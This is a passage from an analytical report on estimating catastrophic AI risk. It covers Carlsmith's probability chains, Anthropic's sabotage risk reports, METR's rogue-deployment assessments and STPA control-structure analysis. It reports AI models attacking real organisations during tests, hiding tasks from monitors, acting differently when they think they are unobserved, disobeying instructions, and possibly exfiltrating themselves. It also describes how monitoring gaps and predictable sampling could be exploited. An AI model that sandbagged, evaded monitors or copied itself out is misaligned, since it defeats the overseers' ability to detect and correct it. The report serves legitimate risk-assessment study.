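Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI catastrophe, thought Carlsmith's breakdown produced too low a number. A cautious person avoids extreme probabilities, so multiplying their answers for n steps tends to push the result towards one in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspected that splitting the estimate into steps had largely determined it.

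He compared it to a forecast from 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. At even odds for each stage, Trump's chance came to about 2%. But a candidate who survives the first two stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so his chances at the remaining stages should be much higher. Soares made the same argument about AI. If the early premises come true, whatever caused them probably makes the later ones likely too, and people who estimate the later ones in advance rarely adjust enough for this.

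Carlsmith's report anticipated part of this, warning that people may fail to imagine how much they would learn if the earlier premises came true, and that a longer list of premises may lower the answer. Partly for this reason, he also wrote a version with three premises and another that described how humanity avoids catastrophe. Soares thought the shorter version helped but the positive one did not. In the positive version, humanity is safe if any one of the premises fails, so cautious answers push the estimate towards survival. Soares wanted a list of things that must all go right. If survival required three achievements with chances of 50%, 75% and 60%, humanity's chance of surviving would be 22.5%.

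Carlsmith replied that some claims do require several things to happen. Someone winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark eats them should have a low probability, however briefly the event is described. He thought almost any story of an AI takeover required something close to his premises, although he was considering a stronger link between the trillion-dollar disaster and full disempowerment. He also questioned the list of achievements, because humanity might survive without one of them. Anyone who multiplies the achievements' probabilities therefore first needs to consider how likely it is that all of them are necessary.

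Neither framing is neutral, and the bias that Soares describes depends on how well people condition their answers. Bates's survey gives some evidence that they do it badly. When he multiplied each respondent's six answers, the geometric mean of the odds corresponded to a probability of about 2.3%. Respondents gave an average of 23.2% when asked directly for the chance that an out-of-control AGI would cause a catastrophe. The comparison is rough because some answers were missing, and it can't show which figure is closer to the truth. Still, a tenfold gap between estimates from the same people makes it hard to treat the product as their real opinion.

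Soares's estimates show that the chained format doesn't determine the result. He gave Carlsmith's three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and with six premises he got about 69%. He and Carlsmith disagreed most about the third, the chance that deployed misaligned systems disempower humanity, which Carlsmith put at 20%. Soares doubted that the world would see a trillion-dollar accident that stopped short of catastrophe, or that it would learn much from one, and cited the response to COVID-19. Carlsmith cited the reaction against nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Part of the gap may exist because Soares had a somewhat different class of dangerous systems in mind.

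### Direct judgements

Many experts give a probability of catastrophe without breaking it down. In September 2026, for example, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote that AI had a greater than 10% chance of causing human extinction within the next decade, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*. The article's opening summary instead gives the period as "this decade", which would leave only a few years.

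Hubinger's figure resembles Carlsmith's revised one, but the two cover different periods, outcomes and causes. Carlsmith's runs to 2070 and includes futures in which people survive but are disempowered. Hubinger's covers about ten years and counts only extinction, so his estimate would be the more pessimistic if both used the same period and outcome. Hubinger's also covers extinction from AI generally, while Carlsmith's leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse AI that does what they want. Readers who disagree with Hubinger's number can't tell from it whether he expects alignment to fail, containment to fail, or powerful systems to arrive soon.

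A model helps two people find the step they disagree on. In the *Alignment Newsletter*, Rohin Shah put his own numbers into the six premises before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%. He then decided he had underestimated the fourth premise and moved to about 4%. He attributed most of the remaining difference to his greater optimism about possible remedies, and called that difference tiny compared with the overall uncertainty.

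The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes another way to look for the source of a disagreement. In the collaboration, 22 generalist forecasters and domain experts who disagreed about the danger of AI worked on forecasts together.

Answers to separate premises can also show where two groups differ. In Bates's survey, multiplying the answers gave 29.6% for self-described experts and 18.7% for all respondents. Bates attributed almost all of the gap to one question, whether a misbehaving AGI would go on to disempower humanity, which experts put at 75.9% and all respondents at 57%. But using the experts' answer to that question in the calculation for all respondents raises the result only to about 25%, which accounts for a little over half of the gap. The rest comes mainly from smaller differences on whether alignment is hard, whether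 someone would deliberately direct an AGI to cause harm, and whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe.

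## Capability, propensity and opportunity in developers' risk reports

AI developers know more about their own models than any survey respondent, but they often describe the risk in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rates the risk of sabotage by the company's Claude models as "very low but not negligible". METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, also gave no probability in its summary of whether AI agents could escape supervision.

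The argument for rating risk in words is that a number would imply too much precision. Engineers can count the pumps that fail to start, but nobody can count the AI models that corrupted safety research undetected. The bowtie preprint showed how guesses about such things can produce a total with a decimal point. An assessor who writes "low" and gives reasons claims less precision, and critics can examine the reasons directly.

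The drawback of verbal ratings is that assessors can't add or multiply them. If one reader takes "low" to mean 1 in 20 and another takes it to mean 1 in 1,000, both can accept the same assessment while their estimates differ by a factor of fifty. A rating is therefore only as informative as the argument behind it, which depends on how the assessor divided up the risk and what supports each part.

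### Adding up the pathways

For any one pathway to harm, an assessor can multiply capability, propensity and opportunity by the damage that would follow. The total risk adds up the pathways:

Risk = Σ P(able) × P(tries, if able) × P(succeeds, if it tries) × harm

METR calls the three probabilities means, motive and opportunity. A pathway adds no risk if any of them is zero. An assessor who is sure a model can't do something doesn't need to know whether it would try, which is one reason rough ratings are sometimes good enough.

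Anthropic's February report illustrates this with two hypothetical cases. If models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people reviewed everything they produced, Anthropic would consider serious sabotage very unlikely. If models did major technical work with very little supervision, as senior engineers do, it would consider such sabotage highly plausible, and the likelihood would then depend on the models' goals and on how closely people monitored them. Both capability and opportunity are higher in the second case. This is realistic because companies give more freedom to models that do good work, but it means that an assessor can't expect to get the right probability by estimating the two separately and multiplying them.

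Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, both released in September, lists the conditions that make a model dangerous in this way: people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has at least a moderate ability to pursue goals by itself and hide this from its overseers. Reliance and access belong to opportunity, the rest is capability, and propensity isn't on the list. Anthropic thinks that a model meeting these conditions could plausibly do irreversible damage if something directed it towards that end, deliberately or not. It accepts that Mythos 5.1 and some earlier models meet them, so its case for their safety has to rest on propensity and safeguards.

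### Eight pathways

Anthropic used the same list of pathways in February and August 2026, with small changes of wording.

| Pathway | What the model would do |
|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | Quietly do worse work than it could across many safety projects |
| Targeted undermining of safety research | Spoil particular results |
| Code backdoors | Leave hidden weaknesses in software for a later misaligned model to use |
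| Poisoned training data | Plant material that makes future models misaligned |
| Self-exfiltration | Copy itself out of the company and run elsewhere |
| Persistent rogue internal deployment | Keep running on the company's own computers without permission |
| Undermining research at other AI developers | Interfere with the work of companies that use it |
| Undermining decisions in major governments | Distort the advice or analysis that officials rely on |

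Most of these would do little immediate damage. Anthropic counts them because they could make a later catastrophe more likely, and its example is raising the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. If that likelihood were 4%, an increase of half would bring it to 6%. The harm factor is therefore a multiple of a probability that Anthropic doesn't state. Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates of that probability differed more than tenfold.

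The February report also distinguishes marginal risk, the risk Anthropic's systems add to that from other developers, from absolute risk, the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had similar models and practices. A company could truthfully rate its marginal risk as low even if the industry as a whole were dangerous.

### The August equation

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 focuses on Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal system called Model 2. Anthropic does not intend to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The report first defines misalignment as a property of a single computation that a model performs in a given context. A computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal,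 clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles that Anthropic has written for Claude. A hidden plan counts as misaligned under this definition even when the model's answer looks harmless.

Anthropic's August report doesn't count honest mistakes, whereas its February report included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations among the possible causes of sabotage, so the two reports measure slightly different risks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a section-by-section review of the August report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the narrower scope leaves out too much. He points to the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, where he sees mostly incidental harm, including damage to OpenAI's own training process. He also cites Nate Soares's point that an AI system could carelessly start many subagents and create a misaligned situation without being misaligned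 itself.

Anthropic then divides the total expected harm from misaligned computations, after safeguards, into three parts:

Total = covered + uncovered + engineered

Covered harm comes from misalignment that nobody planted and that works through one of the eight pathways. Uncovered harm comes from misalignment that nobody planted but that works through some other route. Engineered harm comes from misalignment that a person or an AI system created on purpose, for example by tampering with training data. Covered harm divides again:

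Covered = known + unknown pervasive + unknown context-dependent

Misalignment is known if there is reason to think that it probably exists. Pervasive misalignment shows up over a broad range of inputs, so developers would expect to see it in training or testing. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in conditions narrow enough for them to miss. Each of the three terms is a product:

Term = chance that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

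The equations have no separate factor for capability. Capability affects the harm, because a model that can't carry out a plan does little damage, and the share that gets past the safeguards. Mowshowitz calls the equations accounting identities, which are true whatever the facts are. The conclusions therefore depend on the ratings, which Anthropic supports with numbered claims.

| Type of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Harm if it occurs | Share that safeguards miss |
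|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High (Anthropic has seen examples) | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No separate rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Low for chance and harm together (Claim 4) | See left | Low (Claim 5) |

Each row contains at least one reassuring factor, but the factor varies between rows. Anthropic accepts that known misalignment exists but thinks it does little harm. Its rating for pervasive misalignment depends almost entirely on such misalignment being very unlikely, because Anthropic doesn't claim it would be harmless.

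### What supports the ratings

Known misalignment includes cases, which Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, where its models attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic calls these actions misaligned but narrow in scope, because the models never stopped trying to solve the exercises. That supports Claim 2 about the models' motives, but their behaviour is less reassuring. When Anthropic altered one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm.

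The argument for Claim 5, that Anthropic would probably prevent most of the harm, has four steps. A model that tried to cause harm would probably try many times. Many of those attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors its models, the monitoring would catch at least one, and staff would then deal with the problem. The chance of catching at least one depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of being caught, the chance of catching at least one is 99.5% with fifty attempts but only 41% with five.

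The four steps apply to reversible damage. For self-exfiltration and persistent rogue deployment, where a single success might be enough to cause serious harm, Anthropic argues that it would detect and contain the problem before such harm followed. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic could reliably stop future models from copying themselves out, and sees no reason to assume that the consequences would be mild if Model 2 did so. He also questions whether Anthropic would notice smaller problems. He reports that models in one evaluation had unintended internet access on 141,006 occasions, including three in which they hacked real websites, and that Anthropic found out only through a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI.

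Four lines of evidence support Claim 3, that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to exist unnoticed. Anthropic didn't see such misalignment in earlier, less capable models that it trained in similar ways. When researchers deliberately trained a model to misbehave broadly, the misbehaviour was easy to spot. Anthropic considers it highly unlikely that a model would behave well throughout training and misbehave only in use. Anthropic's pre-release tests also give such misbehaviour many opportunities to appear.

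The same kinds of evidence support Claim 4, but Anthropic is less confident in it because behaviour that appears only in rare conditions leaves fewer traces. Anthropic also argues that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe through any of the eight pathways, and that current models aren't capable enough. This argument rests on limited capability, so it will weaken as models improve. Mowshowitz objects to treating context-dependent misalignment as the milder kind, because the context might be that the model is confident nobody is testing it. A model that misbehaved only then would count as context-dependent but could be more dangerous than one that misbehaved everywhere.

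On risk outside the eight pathways, Anthropic argues that it has thought carefully about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe and that the eight are sufficient (Claim 7). Mowshowitz finds the list useful but not sufficient. Analyzing eight known pathways doesn't show how much risk comes from pathways nobody has identified. Anthropic's most capable models had also been running for only a few months, too short a time to put much of a limit on the risk in Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row, which covers scenarios not on the list.

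Engineered misalignment is rated low (Claim 8), because planting a capable hidden flaw would be hard and few people would have a reason to do it. Mowshowitz points out that total risk is a sum that includes engineered risk and can't be smaller than it, so total risk can't be very low, however strong the other claims are.

Anthropic reached "low" overall by a different route. It thought its arguments probably still supported a lower rating, but raised the rating from "very low" because the recent incidents had made it less certain. No single factor in the equation explains the change. A rating in words sensibly lets assessors allow for the possibility that their whole argument is wrong, but readers can't see how large the allowance is.

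### If the models can hide what they do

Claim 1, which isn't in the table, is that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. The absence of evidence for severe misalignment is reassuring only if the models couldn't have hidden it. Anthropic concedes in the August report that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false, and lists that possibility among its concerns.

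The claim covers several separate skills. In its April risk update for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) examined opaque reasoning (working something out without writing it down), keeping secrets, and acting carefully and decisively, along with the risk that a model deliberately underperforms in tests. The August report relies on similar evidence that models are bad at reasoning invisibly, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and acting only on rare, chosen occasions. This last skill matters for Claim 5 because a model that could wait for a few good opportunities would make, for example, five attempts instead of fifty.

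Mowshowitz points out that tests of these skills are circular, because a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise the test. In the cybersecurity incidents, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence in its surroundings that it was on the real internet. Anthropic found its actions consistent with knowing that it was on the real internet. If a model's written reasoning can differ from whatever guides its actions, that reasoning is weaker evidence for Claim 1.

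Anthropic's September system card updates the claim for Mythos 5.1, the first model to do better than Mythos Preview in these tests. In LinuxArena, which tests whether a model can complete a hidden task without a monitor noticing, its performance was 1.6 to 2.1 times that of Mythos Preview. Against a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time without extended reasoning and 13.9% of the time with it. Mythos Preview had succeeded 15% of the time in both settings against the older monitor in use when it was released. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly more able to undermine current oversight than Mythos Preview had been to undermine the oversight in place at its release, and that Claim 1 was not significantly weaker.

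That comparison sets a newer model and a newer monitor against an older pair. It is the right one for deciding whether today's safeguards are adequate, but it mixes capability with opportunity. The model became better at hiding, and Anthropic offset part of the gain by improving the monitor. On this reading, Claim 1 will stay true only if monitors keep improving about as fast as models do.

### Multiplying the averages

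Because several ratings depend on Claim 1, they would all be wrong together if it failed. Suppose that an assessor sees a 10% chance that a model has strong covert capabilities. If it does, it can probably carry out a harmful plan, the tests that found little sign of bad intent are unreliable, and monitors would often miss an attempt. If it doesn't, all three factors are much smaller. (The figures are invented.)

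| Case | Capability | Propensity | Opportunity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong covert capabilities (10%) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| No strong covert capabilities (90%) | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Average of each factor | 0.18 | 0.029 | 0.14 | 0.0007 |

An assessor who estimates each factor separately and then multiplies gets the bottom row, 0.0007, or about 1 in 1,400. The correct method weights the two products:

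0.1 × 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.0091

This is about 1 in 110, more than twelve times as high. The assessor estimated each factor's average correctly, but multiplying the averages doesn't account for the hidden condition that affects all three, as the difficulty of alignment affected both release and containment in the earlier example.

Ratings in words make this even harder to see than numbers do. Someone might reasonably call 0.18 and 0.14 "fairly low" and 0.029 "very low", and a reader would conclude that the chance of all three together is extremely low. The example also shows which further research is worth doing. The dangerous case accounts for 99% of the risk, so halving the opportunity in the safe case changes the total by less than 1%. Reducing the chance of the dangerous case from 10% to 1% would cut the total to about 0.001.

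Anthropic's factors are conditional, which is meant to prevent this error. Claim 6, for instance, is about how much harm Anthropic would prevent if pervasive misalignment existed without its knowledge. But Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic rated its safeguards without properly imagining that situation. If severe misalignment were present across a broad range of inputs and nobody had noticed, the monitoring must already have failed, so he sees little reason to expect it to then stop the harm. He allows that "somewhat likely" is a modest claim. Still, of all the ratings in the table, this one most needs to be estimated as if the undetected misalignment were real. The four lines of evidence for Claim 3 raise a similar problem. They are less independent than they look, because they all depend to some degree on the assumption that Anthropic would have seen misalignment if it had been there.

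### Outside assessments

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, applies means, motive and opportunity to four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose. It assessed companies instead of individual models so that it could repeat the exercise periodically, regardless of when models were released.

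METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, in which agents run autonomously without human knowledge or permission, and keep it going against various levels of security and monitoring. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

The reassuring part of that conclusion depends on capability alone. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months, and it tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026. Once agents have the capability, an assessor will need good evidence about motive or opportunity to reach the same conclusion, and covert capabilities would undermine evidence about motive.

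METR was unusually open about the limits of the exercise. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could leave without public notice, so readers can't know whether others took part and withdrew. Companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR noted this only where it considered the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It acknowledged that its dependence on good relations with the companies it assesses affected its judgement calls. But unlike in some earlier arrangements, the companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR stands by its conclusions.

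Outside reviewers have also examined Anthropic's reports. For a pilot report on its models as of summer 2025, Anthropic (2025) gave its own Stress-Testing Team and METR the passages it had redacted from the public version, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate.

METR later reviewed Anthropic's argument about sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and thought several subclaims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It said it would have been less confident in its final conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. That record is useful evidence against pervasive misalignment, which some of the model's many users would probably have noticed. It is much weaker evidence against sabotage inside Anthropic or behaviour that appears only in rare conditions.

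METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is more critical. In the February report, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from models automating research and development as very low, and METR judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The criticism is about a different threat from sabotage and doesn't imply that the risk was high. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the authority to request an external review, but it had not requested one for the August report when Mowshowitz wrote about that report. He recommended that it do so next time.

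## The case for analysing control structures without probabilities

The assessments described so far, whether in numbers or in words, estimate how likely a model is to attempt some harm and how likely the safeguards are to stop it. Some safety engineers think this approach misses accidents that happen even when every safeguard works as designed. They would start by asking who is supposed to keep the system safe, what that person or program can do, and why they might do the wrong thing or nothing.

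Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed the best-known version of this approach. Her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a matter of control. An accident happens when the people, software and organisations in charge of a system fail to keep it within safe limits. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) applies this idea to accidents that have not happened yet, without using probabilities.

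### Accidents in which nothing breaks

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The lander's software was supposed to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected the ground. Unfolding the legs produced false signals from these sensors. Engineers knew about the false signals, but nobody had mentioned them in the software requirements. The software treated them as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. No part had broken, so a failure rate for each part would not have revealed the danger.

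Leveson and Thomas argue that splitting a system into parts and recombining their failure rates works only if the parts are independent, behave the same way alone as they do together, and have no feedback loops between them. The failures must also be random, and Leveson and Thomas say the behaviour of software and people is not random. In one of their examples, a manufacturer expected an aircraft battery to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The same malfunction cut power to the valves that should have cleared the smoke.

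That criticism is partly unfair to modern PRA. Nuclear analysts already model operators' mistakes and common-cause failures, which would include losing the battery and the valves together. A fault tree can also include a branch for "sensors report a landing too early", but somebody has to think of that branch first. The stronger claim for STPA is that it helps people do so. Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison with fault trees and similar methods, analysts using STPA found all the same scenarios and many more, at much lower cost. But they are promoting their own method, and the evidence they cite includes presentations at MIT's STAMP workshops.

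### Controllers and what they believe

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) defines a controller as a person, algorithm or organisation that makes decisions to control a process. The controlled process may be another controller. The controller imposes control actions, which are commands or restrictions, and receives feedback, which is information that comes back from the process. Its beliefs about the state of the process are its process model.

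An air traffic controller, for example, gives pilots instructions and gets feedback from radar and radio. If the radar shows an aircraft in the wrong place, a competent controller who follows every rule may still send two aircraft towards each other. That instruction is an unsafe control action caused by an incorrect process model.

STPA defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst plausible surroundings. A chemical plant that releases toxic gas is in a hazardous state even if the wind blows the gas away from the nearest town. An analyst doing a PRA would estimate how often the wind blows toward the town, whereas an analyst using STPA assumes that it does and looks for ways to prevent the release.

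### One case in four steps

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) applies STPA to an AI agent that writes code inside the company that built it. The paper models a generic company using public documents, mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its definition of loss of control includes a time limit, because people must be able to halt or reverse the AI's changes before serious harm is done.

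The first step is to list the losses and hazards. Carlucci and colleagues chose six losses, including the loss of human control over the company's codebase or infrastructure, and eight hazards that could lead to them. One hazard is that the safeguards do not match what the model can do. Another is that the agent works faster than its overseers can detect a problem and step in. Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint, for example, that safeguards must always match or exceed the model's abilities.

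The second step is to draw the control structure. A safety and security team is at the top, followed by the software engineers, the agent and the codebase. The agent is both a controller, because it changes the code, and a controlled process, because the people above it can instruct it, restrict it or shut it down.

The third step is to ask how each control action could be unsafe. It can be unsafe in four ways, shown here for the safety team's command to kill a running copy of the agent.

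| How the action can be unsafe | The kill command |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The agent produces harmful output and keeps running |
| Somebody gives it when it is not needed | The team stops an agent that is working normally |
| It comes at the wrong time | The team stops the agent after the harm is done |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | Does not apply, since killing a process is a single act |

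A false alarm, as in the second row, can make people less willing to give or obey the next command. It can also interrupt the agent halfway through a change and leave the codebase corrupted.

The fourth step is to explain why each unsafe action might happen. The kill command could come too late because the team spots the problem at once but needs approval to act, because the warning is stuck in a queue, or because automated systems have already picked up the harmful code. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate about 250 such scenarios, checked them, and had a second copy of the model group them into 35 general types. They warn that using the model may have skewed which scenarios they considered.

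Timing is easy to miss in a tree that assigns each barrier a probability of failure. Carlucci and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that its monitoring covered about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with a delay of 30 minutes before review. If an agent could do serious damage in ten minutes, the monitor could detect every attempt and still not prevent any of them, so an assessor who looked only at coverage might overrate this barrier.

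### Deception as a flaw in the overseers' picture

The codebase example doesn't require hostile intent from the agent. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) examines how misalignment fits in, using a simple control loop in which people oversee a system that contains an AI. (Steve Barrett, the lead author, is not the Barrett of Barrett and Baum.) For each point in the loop, the paper identifies features of AI that could cause control to fail. Many of the causes it identifies are errors in the overseers' process model.

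| What the overseers believe | What is true |
|---|---|
| Training rewarded the goal they intended | It rewarded a slightly different goal, and the tests could not tell the two apart |
| The AI pursues the goal it was trained on | It learned another goal that looks the same in tests |
| Tests have shown that the AI is aligned | It recognised the tests and behaved well until it was unlikely to be caught |
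| They know how capable the AI is | It has new abilities, or hid some during testing |
| The AI can do the job they gave it | The job is beyond it |
| Conditions in use resemble those in training | Conditions have changed, and so has the AI's behaviour |

The same theory of accidents therefore covers deception. A deceptive AI corrupts the feedback its overseers receive, so they act sensibly on false beliefs and leave a dangerous system running.

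Selective compliance has a similar effect. In this scenario, the AI has goals of its own and obeys only commands that don't conflict with them. Until it receives a command that does, its record looks the same as an obedient system's. Each command it obeys strengthens the overseers' belief that it will obey the next one, including a command to shut down.

Barrett and colleagues tried out their list on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag bomb threats. Staff check samples of both flagged and unflagged chats. In one scenario, the agent can predict which chats they will sample and behaves well only on those. The agency also has a second feedback channel, because it learns of bomb threats from other sources and can compare them with the agent's flags. Deceiving the first channel does not automatically deceive the second, and an analyst who has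 drawn the feedback channels can see which ones the agent can influence.

In the example, the agent also disobeys with good intentions. Staff tell it to flag every conversation that contains a certain term. The agent realises that this would overwhelm them with false alarms and ignores the instruction. Staff notice the missing flags and force it to comply, which makes them more likely to overlook a real threat. A fault tree with a box for "agent disobeys" would treat the disobedience as a failure, although the correction causes the danger.

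Barrett and colleagues found the framework straightforward to apply, but this is modest evidence because they wrote both the list and the example and did not compare STPA with other methods. They covered only one kind of control loop, in everyday operation, and left out groups of AI agents and systems that improve themselves. They did not try to solve alignment, so their analysis can show where a hidden goal would do damage but not how likely an AI is to have one. They left open whether the approach would work for an AI far more capable than people, but suggested that if no control structure could hold such a system, the exercise might at least persuade its designers not to build it.

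### Controls that weaken in ordinary use

STPA starts from a company's intended control structure. Carlucci and colleagues used two more methods to look for problems in the published plans and in everyday practice.

Carlucci and colleagues checked whether developers' published safety frameworks and the relevant laws name someone responsible for each control. They found no named owner for four controls, including incident reporting and the authority to pause or restrict a model. The documents name someone who can widen a model's deployment before a full audit, but nobody who can narrow it. Companies may well have such people without saying so, as they acknowledge, but outsiders can't check.

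The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) analyses everyday practice by looking at how small, normal variations in people's work can combine into an accident. Suppose that over several months a company grants an AI coding agent a few exceptions to its permissions, drops monitoring rules that never catch anything, and leaves its review rules unchanged while the agent submits more and more code. Each decision is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressure to work faster, and each reduces the margin of safety. A mistake that several layers would once have caught can now pass through all of them. The agent's explanations of its code can also make even careful reviewers less independent of it, because a reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to check whether the code does what the agent says.

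These patterns are plausible, but Carlucci and colleagues did not observe them in a real company. FRAM is meant for studying work as people actually do it, but they had only public documents. FRAM also assumes that everyone is trying to do a good job, so it does not fit an agent that deliberately works around the controls. They conclude that developers should use methods like these alongside tests of the model itself, and that regulators should consider asking for regular figures on whether controls still work, such as the time between an alert and an intervention. Sensitive details could go to an auditor in confidence.

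### Which hazards matter most

A company that analysed its control structures without probabilities would have a long list of things that could go wrong and little guidance on which to fix first. Leveson and Thomas reply that analysts can rank the results by the losses they lead to, and Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, suggests concentrating on the hazards that stakeholders consider most serious. These methods help when some losses are worse than others, as a crash is worse than a delayed flight. They help much less with loss of control, because seven of the eight hazards that Carlucci and colleagues identified can lead to the loss of human control over the company's systems.

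They deliberately did not rank their findings, leaving that to people inside a company with access to its incident records. They also accept that other analysts might have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards. Their links between findings are open to argument. For instance, they trace the late kill command to the mismatch between safeguards and capabilities, but not to the hazard that the agent works faster than its overseers can respond, though that hazard seems to describe the problem at least as well.

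Sometimes a company doesn't need a ranking. If its agent can act within ten minutes and its reviewers need thirty, it can hold back risky changes until someone has reviewed them, whatever the probability of an attack. Constraints like this resemble the deterministic requirements that Touzet and colleagues want alongside probabilities. But having a person review every line of code would be very expensive. To decide whether to pay for that review, or whether to release a model without it, a company has to judge how much risk it would remove. STPA provides no way to estimate that reduction or to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

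### Scenarios for a PRA to estimate

The most practical reply is that the two methods do different jobs and can be used in sequence. Mylius argues that even if a developer can't make a watertight case for safety, STPA would give its risk assessment better inputs than the unstructured workshops and expert discussions that companies describe in their safety frameworks. Carlucci and colleagues likewise present their findings as candidates for someone else to prioritise.

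The late kill command shows what this could add. Suppose that an agent has a 1% chance of attempting something harmful in a year and that the monitor misses 10% of attempts. An assessor who considers only those two steps gets 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. Now suppose that when the monitor does catch an attempt, the team acts in time only half the time:

0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.0055

The estimate is now more than five times as high, although the monitor is just as good as before. (The figures are invented.) The company could also measure the new input by running drills and timing the response.

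Turning a whole STPA into a PRA would take further work. Slow approvals, overloaded reviewers and a stuck warning might all delay the same command, so adding up the probabilities of those scenarios would count one accident several times. The analyst would have to rearrange them into separate branches of an event tree. A hazard such as outdated safeguards may also last for months, so the analyst would need to estimate how long it lasts and what might go wrong in the meantime. Neither Mylius nor Carlucci and colleagues carried their analysis that far.

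Carlucci and colleagues rejected quantitative modeling for their own study for three reasons. There is no established way to break loss of control into steps, there has never been a catastrophic case, and tests of a model's propensity to misbehave are too immature to supply reliable inputs. STPA could help with the first problem by producing candidate steps. The second is familiar in nuclear PRA, where analysts work from records of smaller failures. Even a thorough list of scenarios would not solve the third, which is harder still if the agent can choose when to misbehave.

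## Whether a system that chooses its actions has a failure probability

Years before AI developers wrote risk reports, counterterrorism analysts argued over threats that choose their actions. In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security used PRA for a national bioterrorism risk assessment. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) criticized its mathematics and questioned how it modeled terrorists. The reviewers wanted analysts to assume that a terrorist makes the best available choice at every step, so that the probability of an attack would be an output of the model rather than an input.

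Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the older approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They agreed that terrorists adapt, but argued that an analyst can estimate the chance of an attack given today's defences and revise the estimate when the defences change. They saw "no fundamental difference" between this and judging the probability of an earthquake or an engineering failure.

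They also thought numbers would prevent misunderstandings. In 1951, US intelligence officers called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, meant odds of 65:35 in favour, but the State Department had taken the phrase to mean something much less likely. When Kent asked his co-authors what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20:80 to 80:20.

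Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, criticizing a formula that multiplies the probability of an attack by its chance of success and by the damage it would do. The sum over pathways that METR and Anthropic use has almost the same form, so the objection matters for AI too.

### An attacker who responds to the assessment

Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defenders will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they probably won't work, so he chooses the third. The attacks the experts thought most likely now have no chance of happening. Another attacker might choose whichever attack the experts think would work best. Any ranking would then come true, even one from a random number generator. Brown and Cox conclude that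 the true risk depends on the attacker's decision rule, which the formula leaves out.

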